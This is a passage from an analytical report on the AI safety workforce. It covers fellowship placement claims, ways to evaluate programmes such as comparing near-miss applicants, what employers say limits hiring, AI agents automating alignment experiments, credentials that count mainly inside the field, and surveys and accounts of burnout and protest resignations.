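| Anthropic Fellows | More than 40% of first cohort joined Anthropic | Copy of the programme page |
| AI Safety Camp | 8 of 101 people plausibly changed career because of it | Outside assessment |

MATS's best-known claim used to be that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety, though some announcements limited this to people who graduated before 2025. MATS now gives 75 per cent for everyone who graduated before 2026. If the older alumni are still at 80 per cent, the figure for the 200 or so fellows of 2025 must be about 70 per cent. They have had less time to find jobs, so the lower figure doesn't show that the programme is getting worse. Many of them would also have spent part of 2026 on MATS-funded extensions, and it isn't clear whether MATS counts them as working in the field.

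For a survey published in 2024, MATS wrote to alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, including 29 per cent who were doing research independently. Only 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment. The share working on alignment among all alumni of these programmes could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on it, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

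MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. The anonymous site warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and it recommends treating the results as an upper limit. The results by cohort in *Where do MATS alumni go?* look implausibly high even as an upper limit. They show all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at a leading AI company, and 94 per cent of the same people at an AI safety organisation. The answers on how MATS had helped are more believable. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), then a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The summary also wrongly ranks connections and credentials above skills.

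The most discouraging results come from fellows who had already won an extension. MATS tried to follow up with the 36 people whose extensions ran from April to July 2024, and reached 18 of them about five months after the extensions ended. Of those 18, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety. A third were independent researchers and 22 per cent were doing doctorates. Three had no paid work, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. Most had hoped to join an existing safety organisation or AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed to join a leading AI company and did so.

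The cohort had 18 people, so each one accounts for nearly six percentage points. The companies have also expanded since then. The cohort does show that someone counted as a full-time worker in AI safety may be living on a short grant. In the survey at the end of the extension, most fellows considering independent research worried about its stability.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Of the 647, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so about 13 had done others both before and after.

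| Fellowship | Alumni in the sample | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

Clay thought that all nine programmes should lead straight to a job, and that it was inefficient for more than a tenth of people to need another fellowship. One reader replied that some people may need six months to change career while others need three. The table doesn't show who is right, but it suggests that fellows use some programmes as stepping stones to others. People were three times as likely to do another fellowship after ERA, a Cambridge programme, as after MATS. The true rate of repeat fellowships is probably higher than the recorded rate, because people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes.

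Clay also estimated that about 80 per cent of the 647 were still working in AI safety, and about 4.5 per cent were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These were quick judgements without a formal definition, and the sample leaves out alumni who never mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. The 80 per cent figure agrees with MATS's rough estimate but is itself too rough to confirm it.

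### Who would have got there anyway

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit published a comparison group, so their placement rates can't show what difference the programmes made. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Several asked participants whether the programme had made the difference, which people find hard to judge about their own careers. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines two quite different answers.

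Thomas-Walters focuses most on another answer in that survey, in which 30 per cent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. The objection is that people this keen are the most likely to find another way into the field. This is a good objection but incomplete, because a fellow might come unpaid to work with a mentor they couldn't get elsewhere. In that case the programme mattered a great deal, even though the stipend didn't.

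Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, identified 8 of 101 people (7.9 per cent) who plausibly moved towards AI safety because of the camp. In its survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody who failed to reply had changed course, that would be 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6 per cent. Arb considered the 7.9 per cent figure the most reasonable. It isn't comparable with LASR Labs' 90 per cent, because Arb estimated how many people the camp had added to the field, whereas LASR counted how many of its alumni ended up there.

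At $40,800 a fellow, MATS would spend about $82,000 for each researcher it added if half its fellows entered alignment only because of the programme, and $204,000 if a fifth did.

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. A programme would take its old application scores, find the lowest score among those admitted, and look up everyone just above and just below it eighteen months after the decision. LinkedIn and conference proceedings would show who was working full-time on AI safety and who had published, so no survey would be needed. The two groups should have been about equally able, so any sharp jump in outcomes at the cut-off would be the effect of the programme. The programme would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way.

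The design depends on the order of applicants near the cut-off being mostly luck, and the MATS data suggest that it is. The design would still be awkward to apply to MATS. The second stage has a clear numerical cut-off, but people just above it rarely got offers, so comparing them with people just below it wouldn't show the effect of a fellowship. Offers depend on the mentors' rankings, and each stream has its own cut-off. The comparison would have to match the last person each stream accepted with the first on its waiting list, leaving out anyone who later got a place from that list.

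Comparing fellows from just above the admission line with people on the waiting list would also need several rounds of data. Suppose half of the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list end up in alignment. A comparison with 63 fellows would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if about 74 per cent of the fellows ended up in alignment. With three rounds of that size, 64 per cent would be enough. Smaller programmes would have to pool their records.

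Many rejected applicants apply again, and others go to Astra or LASR. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next best option. That would help a donor choose between programmes, but it wouldn't show what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

In reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd argued that MATS mainly aims to speed people into safety careers, not to bring in people who would never have come otherwise. A comparison of near misses could test that too, by recording how long each group took to get a first job. Kidd also objected to choosing fellows at random, because advanced AI may be only a few years away and giving the best mentors weaker fellows would waste some of that time. This is a reasonable argument against a trial, but it doesn't apply to a study of past rounds, which would not take a place from any fellow.

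Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would otherwise have hired. A fellowship adds a researcher to the field only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. If a laboratory has one vacancy and hires a MATS fellow instead of an equally good candidate from outside the programme, the field gains nobody. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had looked into whether this happens.

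## What employers say limits hiring

How many researchers fellowships add to the field depends partly on what now limits hiring. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed and why they had trouble hiring. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, so as to cover AI companies, non-profits, commercial safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The report summarises impressions and seldom gives the number of people who held a view. Few of the interviews were about governance, so the findings on technical research are firmer.

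### From scarce supervisors to personal references

Interviewees said senior researchers are the main shortage. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money for ten recruits may be able to supervise only two. Because it can't spare time for training, it hires people who need very little, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

When a recruit turns out to need help, colleagues with no time to spare have to provide it. Managers therefore rely mainly on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. MATS found that managers learn far more from this than from qualifications, interviews or even publications. Academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

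This would explain how employers can complain of a shortage while rejecting most applicants. It would also explain why fellowships matter to them, since a fellowship gives someone they trust twelve weeks to watch a candidate work. It is compatible with MATS's surplus of willing mentors too, because mentoring a fellow takes an hour or two a week for a few months, whereas an employee needs managing for years.

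Internal headcount limits also stopped some larger organisations from recruiting, even though they had senior staff with time to supervise. AI companies have many safety jobs building protections into products, for example making a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding. They mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who know the company's systems, and nobody can learn the work outside such a company.

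Pay is another possible explanation, and MATS's report doesn't test it. A non-profit that reports a shortage of senior researchers may mean that it can't find them at the salary it can offer. More mentoring wouldn't solve that problem quickly, but higher salaries might.

Interviewees disagreed about how long a trial should be. Some thought that three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

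### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS divides the people employers want into three types. The table gives its account of the demand for each.

| Type | What they do | Demand in late 2025 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly on an established research agenda | Strongest | Falls within two to five years as AI takes over routine work |
| Connector | Starts a new line of research | Low in the past, since one founder usually set the agenda and everyone else iterated | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
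| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, or turns research into policy advice | Growing | Continues to rise |

Someone who tries twenty variations of a known method for detecting deception in a model is an Iterator, while the person who first suggested looking for deception inside the model was a Connector.

Employers' hiring needs may differ from the field's needs. An organisation hires people to carry out its agenda, and a Connector might prefer to pursue a different one. MATS suggests that training people who can set new agendas may do more good than adding staff to existing ones. But new Connectors also need employers, and a reader of the report worried that jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear.

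The same reader asked how well MATS's previous hiring report, from May 2024, had held up. MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked, but its impression was that the three types were still sound. It added that AI companies still wanted Iterators but increasingly looked for ones with exceptional judgement. Hiring managers know whom they would hire this month, but nobody has shown that they can predict whom they will want in two years. Physics departments in the early 1960s, for example, would probably have predicted strong demand, and demand later fell.

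### Jobs that few programmes prepare people for

In late April 2026, Weronika Żurek collected every post and document she could find on hiring in AI safety from roughly the previous three years. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), she agrees with MATS that the field has plenty of junior researchers and too few senior ones. She adds that research managers are especially hard to find, though they needn't be outstanding researchers.

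Żurek mainly complains that training programmes overwhelmingly produce researchers. Vacancies for generalists, such as programme managers, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want people who already understand the field. Newcomers usually gain that understanding on a fellowship, but most fellowships select for research skills, so personal contacts may be a generalist's best way in. Senior operations staff are even scarcer, because candidates who are committed to the field tend to lack experience, and experienced candidates tend not to be especially interested in AI safety.

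The shortage of operations staff makes the shortage of supervisors worse. If no one else can run recruitment, contracts and budgets, a senior researcher has to do it and has less time to supervise junior staff. Żurek thinks hiring one good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers.

She also reports an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or more than $3 million each. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that when the organisation isn't doing something useful, it's often because nobody has had time to think about it. Grantmaking teams are growing, though. Longview Philanthropy, another donor, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

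There is a reasonable case for recruiting researchers first and letting some become managers. A manager in a technical organisation has to decide which projects to prioritise, and it is probably easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager enough machine learning. That argument is much weaker for roles in finance, events or recruitment. Żurek points out that skill in research doesn't imply skill in leading an organisation.

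Readers objected to Żurek's claim that there are almost no experienced field-builders outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities. One pointed to environmental, labour and civil-rights organisations, which have decades of experience recruiting and organising people. An organiser from one of them would have to learn about AI, but fellowships already pay researchers while they learn.

The two reports are not independent evidence. Żurek warns that most of her review leans heavily on MATS and on Kidd, its co-director, who also commented on a draft. Her further support for the shortage of senior researchers comes from BlueDot, another training organisation. She had been around the field for only four months. She found almost nothing public about hiring for policy jobs and no systematic evidence of a shortage of founders or leaders, though she suspects there is one.

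MATS benefits when people believe fellowships are essential to hiring, and its report ends by inviting donations. But a training organisation gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb the juniors it produces, so the finding about supervisors is more believable than the recommendations based on it, several of which a fellowship could carry out. Records of how long vacancies stay open and what happens to rejected candidates would be better evidence than either report.

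### What AI agents already do

The interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Less than a year later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) showed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do some of that work very well.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten model failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, wrote up the method and ran it, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results, which all the agents could see. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

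For comparison, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, would cost roughly $130, excluding the computers that train the models. A researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't see results and try again. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

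The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Many employers would still consider them fairly junior, so the study is quite direct evidence about the people now looking for research jobs, at least for problems with a clear score.

AI agents are worse than experienced researchers at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), such researchers scored safety research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The team then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. Researchers from a different discussion pair would have picked the same winner an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

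With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have been guessing. It was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might have improved both the researchers' and the model's scores. But general ability doesn't seem to help much, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

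Other tests show a similar split between choosing a problem and working on one. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to make progress. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

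In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues asked six models to write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published work in broad direction, but their specific approaches were far from those researchers chose. This test rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

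### Junior posts and the next mentors

Iterators mostly do the part of research that agents now do best, so an employer with a clear measure of success has less reason to hire an iterator. Agents can't yet replace a whole employee, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for staff. Employers therefore seem more likely to offer fewer junior posts for each senior researcher than to offer none.

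Automation may also make the supervision shortage worse. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. If an hour spent directing agents produces more than an hour spent teaching a junior, the organisation gives up more research for each hour of mentoring than it used to.

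Someone still has to train the next generation of mentors. Today's mentors presumably learned to judge ideas by running experiments and seeing which of their guesses were wrong, and people who never get a junior post may never learn this. In the earlier calculation of mentor capacity, halving the share of trainees who become mentors cuts growth in the number of mentors from 16 to about 9 per cent a year. The shortfall would appear only several years later, when the missing juniors would have been ready to supervise. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others, because a junior it trains can take a job elsewhere.

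Agents could have the opposite effect. A fellow who once ran three experiments in twelve weeks might now run fifty, and so learn faster which ideas fail. Nobody seems to have measured whether people learn judgement as well by directing experiments as by building them. A fellowship could find out fairly easily by asking fellows to predict each result before the agents run the experiment, and seeing whether their predictions improve. The predictions would also give employers some evidence of a fellow's judgement.

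Experienced researchers often disagree about what good judgement is, so better evidence would be useful. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. A mentor may praise a fellow's research taste partly because they like the same projects.

### Credentials that count inside the field

Much of the prestige people earn in alignment research doesn't carry over to other fields. A reference from a well-known alignment researcher can get someone a job in Berkeley, but a hiring committee in another subject won't recognise the name. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people in AI safety built their own system for training, funding and publishing. Transformer covers AI, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports much of the field. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more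 selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the forum, they have to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

Alignment researchers have good reasons to share work online without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overloaded, and some hand the work to chatbots. A post on LessWrong can get detailed comments quickly. Machine-learning researchers outside alignment also rely heavily on preprints, which are papers posted online before review.

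Other reasons for not publishing are weaker. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy. A field that publishes only for its existing members gives up one of the easiest ways to reach new people.

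A small research community loses useful criticism. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. A small community can also make a topic fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on the topic. Such changes are a risk for anyone who specialised in a topic because their mentors valued it.

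Publishing on forums instead of at conferences hurts individual researchers most when they leave the field. Ten well-received forum posts may help someone get another alignment job, but employers outside the field probably value them much less than one or two conference papers.

Researchers at AI companies can also end up with little published work to show. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. But outsiders recognise OpenAI's name, so its former staff have a credential that someone leaving a small non-profit lacks.

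Hiring through trusted colleagues also disadvantages people outside their networks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A reader of Żurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, which leaves researchers elsewhere with few chances to meet the people whose references employers trust.

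MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a standard evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help alignment employers compare candidates, but it wouldn't help a fellow who later applied to a university or an ordinary technology company. A conference paper helps with both kinds of employer but takes a few more weeks to write, and LASR Labs already includes that time in its thirteen-week programme.

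## Surveys and accounts of burnout and leaving

When people in AI safety talk about losing researchers, they often mix up four things. Some people never get a post, some decide they would rather do something else, some become exhausted, and some resign in protest at what their employer is doing. More jobs would help someone who can't get a post, and a lighter workload might help someone who is exhausted, but neither would keep a researcher who thinks their company is endangering the public. Hiring managers rarely hear from people who have stopped applying, and training programmes lose touch with many of their alumni. Nobody seems to have counted how many people leave for each reason, so most of the evidence comes from individual accounts.

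### Four years of trying to get in

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn 2020) is an unusually detailed account of failing to find a position. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, Japan, far from any group of alignment researchers. He didn't want to move, for family reasons.

| Period | What Möhn did | Support |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 to March 2017 | Ran experiments on interrupting programs that learn by trial and error, and spent much of the year applying for alignment jobs and internships | Research student at Kagoshima University |
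| April to December 2017 | Began coding a planning algorithm to persuade one organisation to hire him | Part-time job |
| May to December 2018 | Applied to the research organisation Ought, which didn't hire him, and improved its software anyway | Part-time job |
| January 2019 to January 2020 | Wrote more software, listed 23 possible research projects and ran experiments for one of them | Nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano |
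| Early 2020 | Applied to two grant-making funds, which both rejected him | None |

Möhn lived on $5,000 a month while he had funding. As a freelancer, he had to pay his own social insurance out of it and save for periods without a grant.

His main problem was that he needed money to buy time, time to get results, and results to get more money. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he didn't know anyone who could have convinced the two funds of his potential. He could have met such people at conferences and summer schools, but he missed the best ones and felt he couldn't afford the rest. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to support himself from March to May, and he gave up in March.

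Möhn also had little feedback. He could tell whether software worked, but he doubted that his research was useful. He later thought he should have spent the first two years learning machine learning instead of moving from one research area to another. He ended up studying the basics three times. Each job application took up to a week, which distracted him from research.

In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing aspiring safety researchers, asked what would have made the difference. Möhn wished that from early 2016 he'd had a patient mentor who called him weekly by video, noticed the gaps in his knowledge, and told him to study for a year or two. Linsefors guessed that most people in his position would quit after a few years without better support, though she had only just started her interviews.

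Möhn's departure was partly a choice. He could have gone back to part-time work and tried again, but after four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something fun. He found a software job and later helped run applications for another AI Safety Camp.

His explanation is hard to judge. He blames mostly himself and says everyone treated him well, so he may underestimate how little the field offered. Rejected applicants also seldom find out why. Some of what he lacked is easier to find now, such as a remote mentor through SPAR, but the selective fellowships still reject most applicants.

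Another commenter became interested in the risks of advanced technology through online mailing lists in the late 1990s and decided around 2005 that alignment research was beyond them. They became a software engineer, gained confidence, and in 2017 began doing unpaid alignment research in their spare time. A 2010 survey would have counted them as lost to the field.

### Leaving by choice

Some people leave because they no longer think the work is needed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative work to keep AI under human control. He expects existing methods to be enough. If he is wrong, the field has lost an experienced researcher, and better pay or support would probably not have kept him.

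Others leave their employer but stay in the field. Geoffrey Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models, to return to California for family reasons and start an alignment non-profit. The institute's staff list would show this as a loss, although the field may have gained an organisation.

### Resigning in protest

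Protest resignations attract the most publicity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, four months after moving there from OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a post in which he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry hasn't taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

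Coxon is also one of eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom New York magazine interviewed. *Why Are Top AI Researchers Deserting Their Companies?* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, reports that his job at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave questions of strategy to other people. By the time he resigned, he was frightened by what the company expected its next models to be able to do.

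His job was to make models more capable, so alignment research didn't lose anyone when he resigned. It may have gained some attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public interest in AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Nobody seems to have checked whether more people then applied to courses or fellowships.

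Safety staff have resigned too. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a news item posted by LampLighter (2026), reports that David Robinson left OpenAI because he thought it wasn't showing "the level of care" that AI requires. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within days of each other in February.

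Protest can be hard to tell from other motives. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The Independent noted that Sharma gave few specifics about the danger and wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only AI. Huxiu reports that of the eight people *New York* magazine interviewed, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. Most had known about the risks when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders.

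Some former employees have stayed in AI safety and now work on independent auditing of AI companies. Others may have left for similar reasons without saying so. Huxiu also reports that companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticise the company.

A few well-publicised resignations are not a mass departure. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's count left at the rate scientists stop publishing, 5 to 13 per cent a year, about 20 to 50 would leave each year for all reasons combined.

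### The 2026 survey on exhaustion

The most quoted figures on exhaustion come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes psychological tools. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results to Rodriguez (2026) in a June interview for a podcast by 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers in fields such as AI safety.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
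| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Psychological challenges at least moderately harm their effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg concluded that most people find the work psychologically difficult but remain well enough to do it.

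People usually describe the survey as having about 80 respondents, but the number who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway through. A random sample of that size would give each percentage a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 points, but this sample wasn't random. Clearer Thinking's invitation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, was open to anyone who worked or had worked on "impact-focused problems", such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. Greenberg gave no separate results for AI safety, and Clearer Thinking doesn't seem to have published the full questionnaire or data.

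The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges and what helps people deal with them, which probably attracted people who had struggled. Suppose 400 people saw it and 80 responded, of whom 36, or 45 per cent, had considered cutting back or leaving. If none of the 320 who didn't respond had considered it, the true share would be 9 per cent.

Respondents picked their problems from a list, and the median respondent chose six. People tend to report more problems this way than they would mention unprompted. The 59 per cent reported "some experience with burnout", which Greenberg said could mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function. That figure is not the share who are burned out now. The 45 per cent includes people who only thought about working less.

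A second survey, Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026), should attract a more balanced group because it invited anyone who engages with effective altruism, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". It isn't limited to AI safety either. Rethink Wellbeing promised results by the end of 2026 but doesn't seem to have published them yet.

Rodriguez had also talked to a couple of therapists who treat people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They described a sequence they often see. People are often excited at first, because they feel they have discovered something important and can help. Many then feel a constant low-level alarm, checking for news and unable to slow down. After longer in the field, some alternate between frantic work and collapse. Therapists see only people who seek help, but if the sequence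 is common beyond their patients, a fellowship's exit survey would reach most people while they are still excited.

*Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times report, describes several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute who took leave or had professional counselling for psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the institute pointed to intense testing before new models come out and the speed at which AI is improving and spreading.

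### Is it the subject or the job?

People in the field disagree about what causes the strain. One explanation is the subject itself, since someone who believes AI may kill everyone can always find a reason to work another hour. A respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" when the need is effectively unlimited. Many respondents feel guilty about resting, and friends and relatives often don't share their fears. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where many alignment organisations are based, colleagues may also be housemates, so conversations about AI can last all evening.

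The other explanation is ordinary working conditions. Many people entering alignment research move between short placements, competing for each one, and some end up without paid work. A postdoc usually has at least a year or two before the next application, whereas a fellow may have only three months. People who favour this explanation add that researchers may prefer to attribute their unhappiness to the importance of their work because that is more flattering than attributing it to a short contract.

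For comparison, in a survey of more than 7,000 postdocs by the journal Nature, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of mental-health concerns related to their work. Research that pooled surveys of doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in about 24 per cent and of anxiety in about 17 per cent. In a 2019 Nature survey of more than 6,000 doctoral students, 36 per cent had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their studies.

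These figures suggest that people in AI safety and similar work are no worse off than young academics, and perhaps less often clinically ill. But the surveys asked different questions. Nature asked postdocs about leaving science altogether, while Greenberg's 45 per cent includes cutting back. Nature's surveys were also voluntary and may have attracted unhappy scientists for the same reason. Comparisons of smaller details are even less reliable. People in the field have cited one that a chatbot compiled, which includes a study of only 62 psychology students.

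Those who blame the subject matter for the distress reply that academia pays badly and trains too many people, whereas AI safety is well funded. If distress is similar in both, they argue, the extra burden in AI safety must come from working on catastrophe. This assumes that most people trying to work in AI safety benefit from that funding. Salaried staff at a large company do, but someone applying for a third fellowship doesn't. Nobody has published a census of how many people are in each position.

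Similar totals don't show similar causes, since the percentages could match even if academics were unhappy about their contracts and alignment researchers about extinction. A better test would compare people within the field. If insecurity is the main cause, people on three-month placements should be much more exhausted than colleagues with permanent jobs who study the same risks. If the subject is the main cause, that difference should be small, and alignment researchers should be more exhausted than machine-learning engineers on similar contracts who don't expect a catastrophe. Clearer Thinking could make the first comparison with its existing data if it asked about employment.

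The limited evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right, and that long hours matter too. Insecure short placements probably don't explain why staff at a government institute needed leave. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters about weeks-long development pushes with more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Those hours would exhaust people regardless of their views on the risks.

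Burnout is also harder to fix in alignment research because the belief that the stakes are high both motivates people and stops them resting. A recruiter who stresses urgency may attract someone who then burns out. Greenberg argues that constant alarm doesn't help people get more done. Olympic athletes, for example, don't train at their limit every day, because they would get injured. He distinguishes motivation based on guilt and self-criticism from motivation based on interest or pride in the work. Guilt often works for a while, which is why people are afraid to give it up.

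### What people have tried

Much of the advice is for individuals. Greenberg suggests choosing a few trusted sources of AI news and ignoring the rest. He compares constant checking to how a friend copes with his fear of flying. The friend flies often but studies the weather before each trip, so he learns that flying is safe only if he has checked, and the fear persists. This is a reasonable account of anxiety, but nobody seems to have tested the advice on alignment researchers. Greenberg's self-help book was due out the day the episode was released.

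Referral services help people find a therapist who won't spend sessions arguing about whether AI is dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* recommends the Mental Health Navigator, built for the effective altruism community. A lack of therapists may not be the main obstacle to getting help. The Navigator lists about 80 providers, yet one coach in the community reported only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences in nearly five years. People may not know about such services or may not want to use them. If so, it would be more useful for employers to arrange counselling than for someone to build another directory.

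Rethink Wellbeing runs peer groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Trained volunteers can lead the groups, so fewer therapists are needed. Staff have said that earlier rounds, for effective altruists in general, may have added four to eight productive hours to participants' weeks. That would be 10 to 20 per cent of a 40-hour week, a very large gain for a free programme. But the estimate comes from the people who run the groups, and people usually seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved without the programme. If the organisers drew lots for who went first, the people still on the waiting list would provide a fair comparison at almost no cost.

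The best-tested way of keeping researchers in a field is still the CeMENT mentoring programme for women economists, which offered advice and contacts, not counselling. Good management might also help keep alignment researchers in the field, but courses and fellowships are easier to promote to donors because organisers can report how many people attended.

If insecurity is to blame, longer posts are the obvious remedy. MATS's extensions partly provide this, but nobody seems to have measured whether they reduce exhaustion or keep people in the field. A funder could test whether longer grants help by randomly assigning half of a group of fellows to two-year grants and the rest to one-year grants, then comparing the two groups after three years. But a budget that supports 20 people for one year supports only ten for two, so the other ten would have no funding, as happened to Möhn when his money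 ran out.
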